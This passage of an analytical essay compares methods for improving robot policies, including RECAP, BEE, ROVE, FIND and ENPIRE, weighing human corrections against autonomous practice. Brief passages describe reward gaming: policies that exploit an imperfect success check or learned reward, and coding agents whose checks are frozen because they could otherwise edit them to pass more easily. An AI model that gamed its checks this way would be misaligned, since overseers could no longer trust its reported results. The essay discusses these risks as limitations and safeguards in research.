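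The robot's own attempts don't indicate the right action, so a policy that simply copies them learns to repeat its mistakes. Either a person has to supply the right action, or the training algorithm has to use the results to identify which of the robot's actions were good. The second option is hard when a mistake causes problems only later. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, a robot picks up a portafilter (the handled basket that holds ground coffee) at the wrong angle and later struggles to fit it into the espresso machine.

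Corrections have a milder version of the same problem. An operator who takes over at the machine may show how to force in a badly held portafilter, which teaches the robot nothing about holding it properly. To teach that, the operator would have to put the portafilter down and pick it up again.

### How RECAP combines outcomes and corrections

RECAP trains a policy on both corrections and the robot's own attempts, so its experiments are relevant to both sides of the argument. In each round, the robot tries the task hundreds of times, and a person marks every attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator steps in to correct the robot. A value function trained on the marked attempts sorts the recorded actions into good and bad, and the policy trains on the sorted actions.

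An estimate of −1,000 from the value function means that about 1,000 steps remain before success. The function learns with hindsight: for every recorded moment, the right answer is the total reward that the robot went on to collect in that attempt. To sort the actions, RECAP compares the estimate at one moment with the estimate 50 steps later, which is one second at 50 commands per second:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now

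Suppose the estimate is −1,000 now and −930 fifty steps later. Each step subtracts one point, so the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = +20. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If an arm instead swings up and crumples the folded shirt, the estimate might fall to −1,200, and the advantage would be −250.

An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts passes. For T-shirts and shorts they let only about 10% pass, because training on careful demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. They add the label to the policy's text input as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both positive and negative actions, but during deployment its input always contains the positive label.

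A made-up case shows what the label does. Suppose the recordings contain 100 grasps of a portafilter, 80 from above and 20 from the side, and that 20 of the grasps from above and 16 of those from the side earned a positive label. A policy that copied the recordings would grasp from the side 20% of the time. A policy asked only for positive actions would do so in 16 cases out of 36, or 44%. RECAP can sharpen the preference further with an exponent β:

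new probability ∝ old probability × (probability among positive actions / old probability)^β

With β = 1 this gives the same 44%, and with β = 2 it gives 72%. Amin and colleagues rely mostly on the threshold, because a high β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, and add a moderate β, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where it helps.

The formula also shows why corrections might matter. If none of the 100 grasps had come from the side, the old probability of a side grasp would be zero, and no value of β could raise it. A neural network can extrapolate a little beyond its data, but the method mostly makes good actions already in the recordings more common. In RECAP, new actions have to come from either random variation in the policy's movements or a person.

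RECAP always labels a person's corrections as positive, regardless of how the value function would have rated them. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always provide good corrective actions. They also list reasons to doubt this assumption: taking over disrupts the task, the quality of interventions varies even among experts, and a person cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. In their account, corrections "serve more to fix large mistakes and overcome challenges with exploration", and the robot refines the details through its own practice.

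### What the RECAP experiments show

The experiments covered four kinds of work, with different mixtures of data. Throughput in the table means successful completions per hour.

| Task | Trials without a person in control | Trials with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
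| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second |
| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success below 90% |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |

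The design doesn't firmly support the conclusion that a robot can improve without corrections, as the T-shirt row suggests, or that harder work needs them, as the box row suggests. The T-shirt policy was already close to its maximum success rate before it began practising, so it had few large mistakes left for a person to fix. It improved mostly in speed, and Amin and colleagues say that corrections became hard to give as the robot approached the operator's speed. For box assembly, they report no run that leaves out the 360 corrected trials, so nobody can tell whether the corrections produced the gain or whether 960 ordinary attempts per round would have done as well.

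In the later conference version of the paper, Amin and colleagues do test training without the robot's own attempts. On T-shirts and shorts, training on only demonstrations and corrections did worse than training on all the data. They also report that the robots collected their data for this task without corrections, so it is unclear how much correction data the comparison contained. They add that the relative usefulness of corrections and autonomous data is "task dependent", and that using both generally worked best.

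A further experiment seems to support autonomous practice more strongly, but the paper's main text and appendix disagree about its data. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt, always from the same flat position, in which the earlier policy often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 trials, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text says it did so without any intervention data, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 correction episodes, which also don't add up to the main text's 1,200 trials. Perhaps the team collected the corrections and then left them out of training. Until that is clear, the T-shirts-and-shorts run is better evidence that a robot can improve without corrections, since the main text and the appendix agree about it.

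Even that run needed raters to judge every attempt on several measures of quality, and Amin and colleagues say their system "is not fully autonomous". A robot that needs no corrections may still need someone to lay out each shirt and judge the result.

### The cost of trial and error

*BEE* argues that practice on a real robot takes time and wears out hardware, and that rewards given only at the end of a task provide little guidance. The space of possible movements is also huge. In its phone-charging task, the robot plans ten steps at a time and the learning algorithm can adjust seven joints at each step, which makes 70 numbers per plan. If each number had to land in the correct half of its range by chance, about one plan in 10²¹ would succeed.

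In practice, a pre-trained policy starts close to a workable movement, and the search tries small variations around it. The amount of trial and error needed therefore depends heavily on how good the starting policy is. This is illustrated by HIL-SERL, an earlier system that Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. *BEE* and *ROVE* both treat it as a reference point for combining reinforcement learning with human takeovers. The operator overrides the robot where it is prone to fail. The system keeps all the experience in one store and the human-controlled parts in another. It draws half of each training batch from each store, so a few minutes of human control can carry as much weight in training as hours of robot practice.

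*ROVE* credits HIL-SERL's combination of demonstrations and live corrections with speeding up learning substantially. But HIL-SERL trains a separate network for each task and doesn't build on a general pre-trained policy. *BEE* tested HIL-SERL on hanging a snack packet on a rack, with 90 training attempts, and on putting a bowl on a plate in simulation, with 45. HIL-SERL succeeded in none of the test trials, even though the operator was in control for more than 90% of the training time. *BEE* attributes this to the small number of attempts, since a policy that starts from scratch needs far more than tens of attempts to learn a task lasting about a minute.

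The table below shows success rates over 60 trials per task for methods that all start from the same VLA, fine-tuned on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task. DSRL cannot use corrections. It searches the random noise from which the VLA generates movements for noise that leads to success. RLT stores corrections together with the robot's own actions. The method that *BEE* proposes trains a small network to adjust the VLA's movements, using corrections as a guide.

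| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL (no corrections) | RLT | BEE | Share of BEE's training under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Snack hanging | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Cloth aligning | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 27.4% |

The DSRL results are consistent with the premise that trial and error is too inefficient. On the packet-hanging task, where the VLA had never succeeded, DSRL reached a 13.3% success rate by practicing without corrections, while BEE reached 85%. But the methods differ in more than their use of corrections, because DSRL can only choose among movements that the fixed VLA already produces, while BEE can change them. *BEE* also tests four reduced versions of its method, but all of them still use corrections. As with box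 assembly, no reported run isolates what the corrections contribute.

The table has other limits. The phone-charging and cloth figures cover only the final, most delicate part of each task. By the rule of three, a perfect score in 60 trials supports only a failure rate below 5%. In cloth aligning, the operator was in control for almost two-thirds of the training, so much of the learning was closer to learning from demonstration than from practice.

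The premise includes damage as well as slowness, and the two lead to different conclusions. If practice is slow, a correction saves time by adding a good action to the data. If practice is dangerous, someone has to be able to stop the robot before it spills the oil, but the robot doesn't have to be trained on what that person did. Danger is therefore a reason for rescue and supervision during practice, and a reason for correction only if the robot could not learn to avoid the danger from the record of where people had to stop it.

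### Whether a person can show the right action

Hu and colleagues give the best evidence that people make good teachers if they follow the right procedure. RaC distinguishes two things an operator may do after taking over. A recovery brings the robot back to a situation that the demonstrations pass through before the point of failure, while a correction brings it forward to one they pass through afterwards. In shirt hanging, moving the hanger back above the shirt is a recovery, and getting the collar onto the hanger is a correction.

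Hu and colleagues ask operators always to recover first, even if that undoes progress. Recovery is easier to learn because it allows more variation. In hanging a shirt, for example, the robot can start from many positions above the shirt, but the collar has to end up in one place. They report beating the previous best results with a tenth of the data and collection time on three real two-armed tasks (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box) and one simulated task. The method also did better than human-gated corrections without a deliberate recovery phase.

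The earlier example of three attempts at a step with a 60% success rate assumed that the robot always gets another try. More generally, let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, and r the chance that the robot gets back to a good starting position after a failed attempt. If it may keep trying, its overall chance of success S satisfies S = p + (1 − p) × r × S, so

S = p / (1 − (1 − p) × r)

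Suppose a robot succeeds on 60% of its attempts. If it can recover from half its failures and try again, its overall success rate rises to 75%, and if it can recover from nine in ten, to about 94%. Teaching it to recover half the time therefore raises its success rate as much as improving each attempt from 60% to 75%, and is probably easier. But recovery doesn't help when a failure breaks something and the robot can't try again.

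RaC compares corrections with more demonstrations and with other kinds of correction, but not with a robot that improves through reinforcement learning. It therefore shows that corrections are a better use of an operator's time than more demonstrations, but leaves open whether the operator is necessary. Recovery may be the easiest part of correction to automate, because it needs less precision. Genie Centurion's rewind button already does part of the recovery in cases where reversing the arms' motion also undoes the damage.

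Other results show that imitating corrections directly can make a policy much worse. *BEE* reports that DAgger lowered success on phone charging from 90% to 63.3%, and attributes the drop to corrections being reliable in some joints and erratic in others. In recordings of people correcting the charging arm, the spread of the corrections was about three times as large in the most variable joint as in the most consistent one.

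BEE therefore trains a separate network, the Correction Model, to predict what a person would change in the VLA's proposed movement and how much such changes vary. While the policy practises, training limits how far it may move away from the predicted human action:

average of ((policy's action − predicted human action) / spread)² ≤ limit

Suppose the policy differs from the predicted human action by 1.5 degrees in each of two joints. If people's corrections typically vary by 1 degree in the first joint and 3 degrees in the second, the first adds 2.25 to the sum and the second adds only 0.25. The policy therefore has to follow the person closely in the first joint but has more freedom in the second to do whatever earns a higher reward.

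When *BEE* trained the policy on the raw corrections instead, the policy had one of the two lowest success rates among the variants tested on snack hanging. This suggests that the gain comes from how the method uses the corrections as well as from having them. RLT's results on phone charging also suggest this. RLT started with the same number of corrected episodes and ended with a lower success rate than the untrained VLA, although it reached 96.7% with about three times as much practice.

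However, consistent corrections are not always good ones. If an operator always approaches the socket from slightly too far left, the corrections will look very reliable in that joint, and the constraint will keep the policy close to that mistake. Corrections from several people might expose such habits, because their habits would differ. The "spread" in *BEE* measures how consistent corrections are in each joint, not whether different operators agree, and the paper leaves work with multiple operators for the future.

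### Clumsy corrections on humanoids

The premise that a person can show the right action is weakest for humanoid robots. *ROVE*, from XPENG Robotics, studies a humanoid with dexterous hands, whose body and hand positions take 50 numbers to describe. When a supervisor sees trouble coming, they pause the policy. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then tries to match the robot's posture before the supervisor hands over control. The operator has little or no sense of touch, and the software translates human movements into robot movements imperfectly. Even skilled operators often begin by hesitating or pulling the hand back.

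*ROVE* calls this opening phase adaptation and distinguishes it from the recovery that follows. It applies the failure penalty of −500 points at the end of adaptation. The value function then scores both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling as leading to failure, and only the recovery as progress.

*ROVE*'s value function is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose half of the recorded attempts from a certain position needed 100 more steps and half needed 500. An ordinary average gives a value of −300. *ROVE* gives a weight of 0.7 to outcomes better than the current estimate and 0.3 to worse ones, which produces −220. An action that leads to an average outcome then falls short of the estimate, so the policy learns to prefer the better recoveries in the data, without the system having to estimate the results of movements that nobody has tried.

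The two test tasks were erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. Human-gated DAgger, which copies every intervention, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the resulting robot often hesitated as its operators had. With *ROVE*'s filtering, success rose over three rounds from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. These rates come from 20 trials on the whiteboard, where successes rose from nine to sixteen, and 30 on the toaster. The gains are large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences between methods are unreliable with so few trials.

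The paper's test of where to put the penalty needs the same caution. Whiteboard success fell from 80% to 50% when the penalty moved from the end of the adaptation phase to the moment of takeover, but that run also used a longer planning horizon, which alone had lowered success to 65%. So the change of timing accounts for about 15 points, or three trials out of 20, which could easily be chance.

*ROVE* supports a weaker form of the premise, in which people can show the right action somewhere in an intervention and the training has to find it. *Q-OIL* came to a similar view of simulated arms, where the operator's action was often no better than the robot's. But this weaker premise also weakens the argument that corrections are necessary. A value function that can separate good human movements from bad ones can do the same for robot movements, and the robot can produce those all night. The more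 reliable the value function, the less the training depends on a person's skill. The person still adds variety by showing recoveries that the robot would seldom find by itself.

Some of that variety may not require anyone to control the robot. *ROVE* also trains its value function on 180 videos per task, recorded by people wearing a head-mounted camera as they did the work by hand, half of them successful and half not. Without these videos, the value function tended to overrate a half-erased whiteboard. The videos show what failure and recovery look like, and no robot has to stop work while people record them. But *ROVE* uses them only to judge movements, so the policy still learns the movements themselves from robot data.

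### Whether new tasks keep producing such situations

Current practice gives some support to the premise about new tasks, because every method here starts its human effort over for each task. RECAP fine-tunes a separate policy for each task and tests it in the same setting where the robot practised. *ROVE* used at least 220 demonstrations for each of its two tasks, then 232 further episodes for the whiteboard and 270 for the toaster. None of these papers measures whether a tenth task would need fewer corrections than the first, so they show that new tasks need human help now, but not that they always will.

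A new situation also doesn't always require new corrections. After training with RECAP, a robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home it had not worked in before, for over two hours without interruption. Its training had included 11 types of clothing, which prepared it for a new jumper or a different table but not for making espresso.

The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that new tasks keep producing situations in which the starting policy is far from success. *BEE*'s results suggest that corrections matter most in these situations. DSRL, which uses no corrections, fell 72 points short of BEE on hanging snacks, where the VLA began at zero, but 7 points short on charging phones, where the VLA began at 90%. The premise weakens if general pre-training gets better at giving robots a good start on unfamiliar tasks.

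Amin and colleagues expect demonstrations to keep defining new behaviours and corrections to keep refining the robot's approach. They think the robot's own experience may become the largest source of data. Corrections could then shrink to a tiny share of the data for each task and still grow in total. Box assembly took 720 trials with corrections over two rounds. If the robot then made 100 attempts a day for a year, those trials would be about 2% of its experience with the task. But a company that kept adding tasks like this would keep needing trials with corrections, unless the robot started out better at the new ones.

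## The argument that robots can improve on their own

A robot that practises overnight makes hundreds of attempts while nobody is there to correct it. If it could learn from them unaided, a company could add robots without adding operators at the same rate. RECAP's T-shirt run used no corrections, but people still judged every attempt. The argument for self-improvement is that software can take over both judging attempts and resetting the task. The robot must also explore safely and start with a policy that already partly works. A robot learning overnight to hang a mug on a mug tree, for example, can fail at any of these requirements.

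After each attempt, something has to return the mug to a place from which the robot can try again. A learned reset skill can do this, but it sometimes fails. In *FLARE* (2026), the skill for resetting the lid of a coffee machine worked 84% of the time, and the one for the coffee pod worked less often. If every failed reset ended the session, an 84% success rate would allow about six attempts on average (1/0.16) before a person had to step in. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Find Something You Can't Do* that putting objects back after an arbitrary failure can be harder than the original task. A robot that could reset any scene might therefore already have most of the ability it is practising to acquire.

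The robot also needs a way to check whether the mug is really hanging. Training makes behaviour that passes this check more common, so if a mug balanced on the tip of a peg passes, the robot learns to balance mugs instead of hanging them.

The robot also has to try unfamiliar movements without causing damage that a reset can't undo. If it drops and breaks a china mug while practicing overnight, it can't continue that night, whereas dropping a steel mug delays it by only a minute.

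Finally, the policy has to succeed occasionally before practice begins. A policy that hangs the mug in half of its attempts takes two attempts on average to get its first success. One that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts takes about 13 hours on average at 76 attempts an hour, the pace of Fang and colleagues' robot.

Roboticists worked on unattended practice before generalist policies existed. In 2017, a method called Leave No Trace trained one policy to do a task and another to reset it. RoboCat, a policy Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned many tasks by imitation, then ran on its own and added its attempts to its training data. Its developers relabelled each attempt with the goal the robot had reached, so an apple placed in the wrong bowl became a correct example of placing an apple in that bowl. In 2024, foundation models (large models trained on general data) took on more of the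 work that supports a robot's practice. RoboFuME used a vision-language model to classify attempts as successes or failures. Also in 2024, Practice Makes Perfect estimated how good the robot was at each of its skills and planned which to practise next.

### Predicted steps to success

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the reward and the human judge with a single prediction of how many steps remain until the robot reaches its goal. The researchers train a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on human demonstrations, both to choose movements and to predict the remaining steps. The prediction needs no extra labelling because each recording already shows how long the person took to reach the goal.

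During practice, a frozen copy of the model scores each movement:

reward = predicted steps to go before the movement − predicted steps to go after it

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the movement gets a reward of 3. If a block slips away and the prediction jumps from 40 to 60, the reward is -20. Once the prediction is very small, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. Training then makes each movement more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

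RECAP's value function also estimates the steps remaining, but it learns from attempts that people have marked. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues' model learns from demonstrations alone, so its estimate reflects how long the demonstrators would have needed from a given position. The estimate can be very sensitive. In a simulated task of pushing a peg into a socket, it shifted as soon as the socket began to slip from the gripper, a movement barely visible in one of the four camera views. But the model has little basis for scoring failures that don't appear in the demonstrations, which the researchers list as a limitation.

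In their main test on real robots, an arm pushed coloured blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". Practice raised the success rate from about 62–63% to 87–88% while adding only about 3% to the number of recorded episodes of this kind. The gain was similar whether the robot had started from 20% or 80% of the available demonstrations. In simulation, a policy trained on a tenth of the demonstrations improved from 45% to 75% success after practice that added a tenth to the robot time. Training on eight times as many demonstrations instead raised success only to 60%.

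Each real-robot experiment ran for about 20 hours with three or four robots and one person. The person gave no labels and stepped in only to put back a block that had fallen off the table or to shuffle the blocks if they hadn't moved for several minutes. The projected ratio for Genie Centurion's best sandwich policy is similar, at three robots per person, but driving an arm is harder work than restoring blocks.

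The most striking result came when the team replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which appeared in none of the robot's demonstrations. A badly aimed push makes a banana spin instead of moving forward. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from about 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips. No one had demonstrated this, which counts against the view that new movements have to come from people. However, the policy already succeeded more often than not before practice, and pushing is a forgiving task for exploration.

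Practice also relied on more outside help than the results suggest. In the peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team added a bonus based on the simulator's record of success. Practising for too long could make a policy worse. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to exploit the reward, and they call for a better rule for when to stop. Until one exists, someone has to measure the robot's actual success rate independently to notice when practice starts making the policy worse.

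### Practising on whatever scene is left

Fang and colleagues' method, FIND, avoids most resets by starting each attempt where the last one ended. The robot works at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Its eight tasks form four pairs of opposites: putting a cube in the bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking the cubes, opening and closing the drawer, and hanging the mug and taking it down. Each attempt has five steps.

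1. A vision-language model examines a camera image and identifies which tasks are possible. If the drawer is already open, the robot can't practise opening it.
2. A fixed rule chooses one of the possible tasks at random, favouring those with a low success rate over their last 20 attempts.
3. The robot carries out the task. A frozen VLA proposes each movement, and a small second network adds an adjustment.
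4. The vision-language model compares an image from before the attempt with one from after it and returns a success or a failure.
5. The result updates the task's recent success rate and serves as the reward for training the small network. The robot then starts again with the table as it is.

The rule in step 2 chooses each task with probability proportional to one minus its recent success rate. Suppose three tasks are possible, with success rates of 90%, 70% and 40%. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the robot practises the weakest task 60% of the time. A minimum weight ensures that the robot still sometimes practises tasks it has mastered, so the system can detect any decline.

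The adjustments in step 3 start at zero, so the robot first behaves exactly as the VLA would. A cap limits their size, and the robot uses one only if the average of ten learned estimates predicts a clearly better outcome with it than without it. This is a sensible way to explore safely, because the robot stays close to movements that already work fairly well, but it also limits what the robot can learn. If the VLA approaches the mug from the wrong side, small adjustments probably won't bring the robot round to the other side.

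Fang and colleagues ran the whole process five times, and people separately measured progress with 20 attempts per task at each checkpoint. Average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, though the improved robot still failed more than a quarter of the time. The final success rate comes from 800 attempts, far more than most robot studies make, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Removing either the preference for weak tasks or the check on adjustments made the improvement much smaller.

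In one representative six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts without human reward labels. People had to restore the scene 30 times, about once every 15 attempts. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had pressed objects together so that it couldn't separate them, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. If each recovery took a minute (a figure assumed for illustration), the robot would need five minutes of help an hour, and one person could cover at most 12 such robots. That person also has to be on site, because a remote operator can't use the arm to pick up a cube beyond its reach.

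Fang and colleagues found that most of these interruptions followed failures that left objects in positions poorly covered by the training data, from which the VLA was bad at recovering. The conditions for unattended practice therefore depend on one another, because a better starting policy would also need fewer resets. On a task the VLA usually fails, the robot would drop more objects, and people would probably have to reset the scene more often.

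### Coding agents that write the resets and the checks

Having two tasks reset each other works only where such a pair exists. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) instead uses coding agents, language models that write and run programs, to build the resets. With feedback from people, the agents first write programs that keep the robot within safe limits, restore the scene and check the result. These programs stay unchanged afterwards. Then, with no person involved, the agents read research papers, change the training code, run the robot, study the logs and keep whatever raises the success rate.

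Keeping the checks fixed matters because an agent allowed to edit them could raise its score by making them easier to pass. The checks also use more than a single image. For pins going into 4-millimetre holes, the agents' check combines the camera view with the depth of insertion and the force at the gripper. For a zip tie, the program tests separately in two camera views whether the strap passes through the head, then combines the results.

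The resets are ordinary programs. To reset a graphics card after an insertion, for example, the program finds the card and its slot in the camera image, grips the card while measuring the force, and carries it back to a waiting position. Where possible, the reset takes the robot straight to the start of the hardest part, such as hovering above the hole with a pin in the gripper. This saves practice time, but a high score may cover only the insertion, not the whole job of picking up and inserting a pin.

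For safety, an attempt ends as soon as the robot leaves its permitted region, and a limit on gripping force makes a badly aimed insertion stall instead of breaking something.

The agents worked on four main tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins, inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, and cutting a zip tie with scissors. The headline result is a 99% success rate, which NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page labels "pass@8", meaning that the robot has up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99%, because 0.56⁸ is about 0.01. Xiao and colleagues reply that the tries aren't independent, since the robot responds to its previous failure, and that recovering from mistakes matters in real use. This defence is fair for pin insertion, where the robot can pull the pin out and try again, but not for a task that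 a single failure would ruin.

For pin insertion, the agents also had to reach 50 successes in a row. By the rule of three, passing one such test supports a failure rate below about 6%. Repeating the test until the policy passes gives weaker evidence. A policy that fails one time in 20 has about an 8% chance of passing a given test, but about a 62% chance of passing at least one of a dozen.

Real hardware was much harder than simulation. Xiao and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, running Kimi K2.6. All three solved the Push-T task in simulation, but two failed on the real version. The researchers attribute the difference to friction, robot behaviour and object movements that vary from one trial to the next.

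Adding robots sped up the research, but not in proportion. Going from one robot to eight, each with its own agent, cut the time needed to solve Push-T from about five hours to two, and pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Push-T took about 5 robot-hours with one robot and 16 with eight. Agents in a larger team spent more time reading one another's work and less time running the robot, and the amount of text they processed grew faster than the number of robots. For a company with idle robots, the faster result may be worth the extra robot time. If the agents need no supervision, the extra cost is for machines and computing rather than labor.

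### What kind of improvement each study shows

"Self-improvement" can mean that a robot gets better at a task or that it gets better at learning tasks. If only the first happens, each new task may take as much practice as the last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of evidence that separate these claims. The last column below applies them to the mug.

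| Level | What a study has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts within one attempt, and the change disappears afterwards | It misses the peg, tries again and succeeds, but starts the next night no better |
| L1 | The robot keeps a gain and does better in later, separate attempts | After a night of practice, it hangs mugs more reliably the next day |
| L2 | The system changes how it learns, keeps the change and uses it in later training | It rewrites its training program and trains the next policy with the new version |
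| L3 | The changed way of learning produces larger gains than the old one, from the same starting point, with the same resources and independent tests | With equal robot time, the new program trains a better mug policy than the old one |

By these definitions, the block-pushing robots and FIND both reach L1, since their policies kept what they had learned and did better in later tests. FIND changes its mix of tasks as the robot improves, but the rule that chooses the tasks stays the same, so this does not count as a change in how it learns. Han and colleagues make this distinction for training schedules in general.

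The ENPIRE agents rewrote the training code and carried the successful changes into later rounds, which is evidence for L2. For example, in the pin task they added a term that keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour, and the team's average success rate rose by 10.8 percentage points. Showing L3 would require comparing the revised training code with the original from the same starting policy. The study's closest test is of transfer to another task. After the pin task, the agents wrote notes on what had worked, and agents given these notes reached a high success rate on inserting a graphics card. The main text gives no figure for agents without the notes, so it is unclear how much the notes helped.

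*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) also reaches L1, with an AI agent making the corrections instead of a human operator. When a simulated robot fails, a model finds a moment shortly before or during the failure, and the simulator returns to it. The agent then demonstrates a recovery, and the original policy takes over again. If the policy still can't make progress, the agent extends its demonstration. On 100 test scenes, the policy trained with these corrections succeeded 88 times, compared with 78 for one that had the same amount of extra training on the old data.

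The test is small, and a gap of that size could be chance. The method also depends on returning to the exact moment before a failure, which is easy in a simulator. On a real table, someone or something would have to put the cloth back exactly as it was. Still, Zhang's agent supplies good actions that the policy wouldn't have found by itself, which advocates of human correction see as a person's special contribution. The agent doesn't improve between rounds, so the policy may eventually run out of things to learn from it.

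Han and colleagues record human involvement separately from these levels, so a study can reach L2 while a team of engineers stands beside the robot, and a robot that needs almost no help may reach only L1.

### How much a wrong verdict matters

Automatic judges are already quite accurate. Fang and colleagues compared five vision-language models with human labels on 100 pairs of before-and-after images. GPT-5.6 Terra, which FIND uses, matched the human labels every time, and the others matched them 95% to 98% of the time. On 100 scenes, the same model identified the feasible tasks 96% of the time. In the main experiment, the model's running estimate of the success rate ended at 70.4%, close to the 71.9% that people measured, so the robot had not learned to exploit the model's errors to any great extent.

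By the rule of three, a judge's perfect score on 100 pairs supports an error rate below about 3%. If the judge gets 3% of successes and 3% of failures wrong over 1,000 attempts, the effect depends on how often the robot succeeds.

| Robot's true success rate | Successes marked as successes | Failures marked as successes | Share of marked successes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | about 30 | 75% |
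| 10% | 97 | 27 | 22% |
| 55% | about 534 | about 14 | 2.5% |

The judge's wrong verdicts hardly matter at FIND's starting point, but a robot that succeeds only 1% of the time would learn mostly from failures marked as successes. A robot therefore needs a partly working policy to start from, both because successes are otherwise scarce and because the judge makes mistakes.

A different problem appears once the robot is very reliable. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain one real failure, but the judge marks about 31 attempts as failures. Training on those verdicts would mostly penalise successful attempts. The judge could still save a lot of labour, because a person could review only those 31 attempts and would find the real failure 97% of the time. Automatic judgement may therefore reduce the human judging needed for rare failures without eliminating it.

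These calculations treat the judge's errors as random, but some aren't. Han and colleagues point out that a picture of a grasp may not show that the object is slipping, and that a part can look properly aligned without being pushed in far enough. A judge that can't detect these failures gives the same wrong verdict every time, and practice then reinforces the mistake. More cameras don't necessarily help, as the peg task showed with its four camera views. The force and depth measurements in ENPIRE's pin check address the problem better, but someone has to realize the task needs them.

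Vision-language reward models can also give contradictory verdicts on the same recorded attempt when the instruction is paraphrased, as *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes. FIND avoids most of this risk by using fixed instructions for its eight tasks, but a household robot would get the same request in dozens of forms.

### Work that the count leaves out

A claim that a robot learned "without human intervention" usually applies only to the practice period. The table lists the human work before and during practice that is reported in these three studies.

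| Study | Before practice | During practice |
|---|---|---|
| Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, block pushing | Large sets of human demonstrations | One person for three or four robots, restoring and shuffling blocks |
| Fang and colleagues, FIND | 400 demonstrations, a list of tasks and rules for when each is possible | 30 scene recoveries in six hours |
| Xiao and colleagues, ENPIRE | Labelled examples of success and failure, feedback on the resets and checks, and demonstrations for some training methods | No human help reported in the second stage |

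Testing adds more human work. Fang and colleagues' final measurement took 160 human-judged attempts in each run, about a third as many as the 456 practice attempts in the representative run. Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the fleet but don't explain what these people did. The five may have set up and maintained the robots, which a company would also need people to do. Han and colleagues warn about the kinds of human work involved: "Eliminating one does not establish the absence of the others". Each kind grows differently as robots or tasks are added.

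Xiao and colleagues reply that people have to set up a task only once for all the robots that use it. This reduces the human work per robot as a fleet grows, but the total still rises with the number of tasks. If setting up one task took 20 hours (an invented figure), that would be two and a half hours per robot for eight robots, and just over a minute per robot for 1,000. But setting up 1,000 tasks would take 20,000 hours, however many robots there were. A company that does one job in many places would therefore gain much more from this approach than a company selling a robot for any household chore.

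The set-up may also come to require less human work. To build an automatic check, people supplied only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specified the required accuracy and speed, and the agents did the programming. FIND's judge relies on a general vision-language model, so adding a task to it takes little more than a new instruction. These reductions come from general advances in AI, so they could continue without further progress in robotics. The number of demonstrations is harder to reduce. FIND needed 50 per task, whether the task was closing a drawer or hanging a mug.

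### Fixed task lists and convenient tables

All eight of FIND's tasks come from a list that people wrote. Fang and colleagues argue that a fixed list keeps the robot to tasks its VLA can attempt and makes it clear how one scene can lead to another. They acknowledge that the method may not extend to tasks whose results don't leave something useful to practise next, and that the robot can only practise if the list covers the situations it gets into.

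This method suits tasks like moving cubes and opening drawers because the robot can undo every action. Frying an egg can't be undone, so a robot could keep practising only if someone supplied fresh eggs and cleaned the pan. A laundry already has a steady supply of shirts for a robot to practise on, although customers may not want theirs used this way.

The objects in these experiments were also mostly harmless. In ENPIRE, the robot is safe as long as it stays within a permitted region and limits its grip. A cooking robot's permitted region would have to include the hot pan, and a gentle grip doesn't stop oil from spilling. So the experiments largely don't test whether robots can explore safely in the tasks where safety matters most.

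As a next step, Fang and colleagues suggest letting the robot invent its own tasks instead of using the fixed list. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues had already tried something similar, training a separate model to look at the table and propose an instruction. They gradually replaced the block-pushing instructions with these proposals while the robots practised. Success rates improved clearly across all the tasks, but the team left the results out of its main findings because some operators had set up the robot stations incorrectly for part of the training.

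## Whether broader training makes one correction serve many tasks

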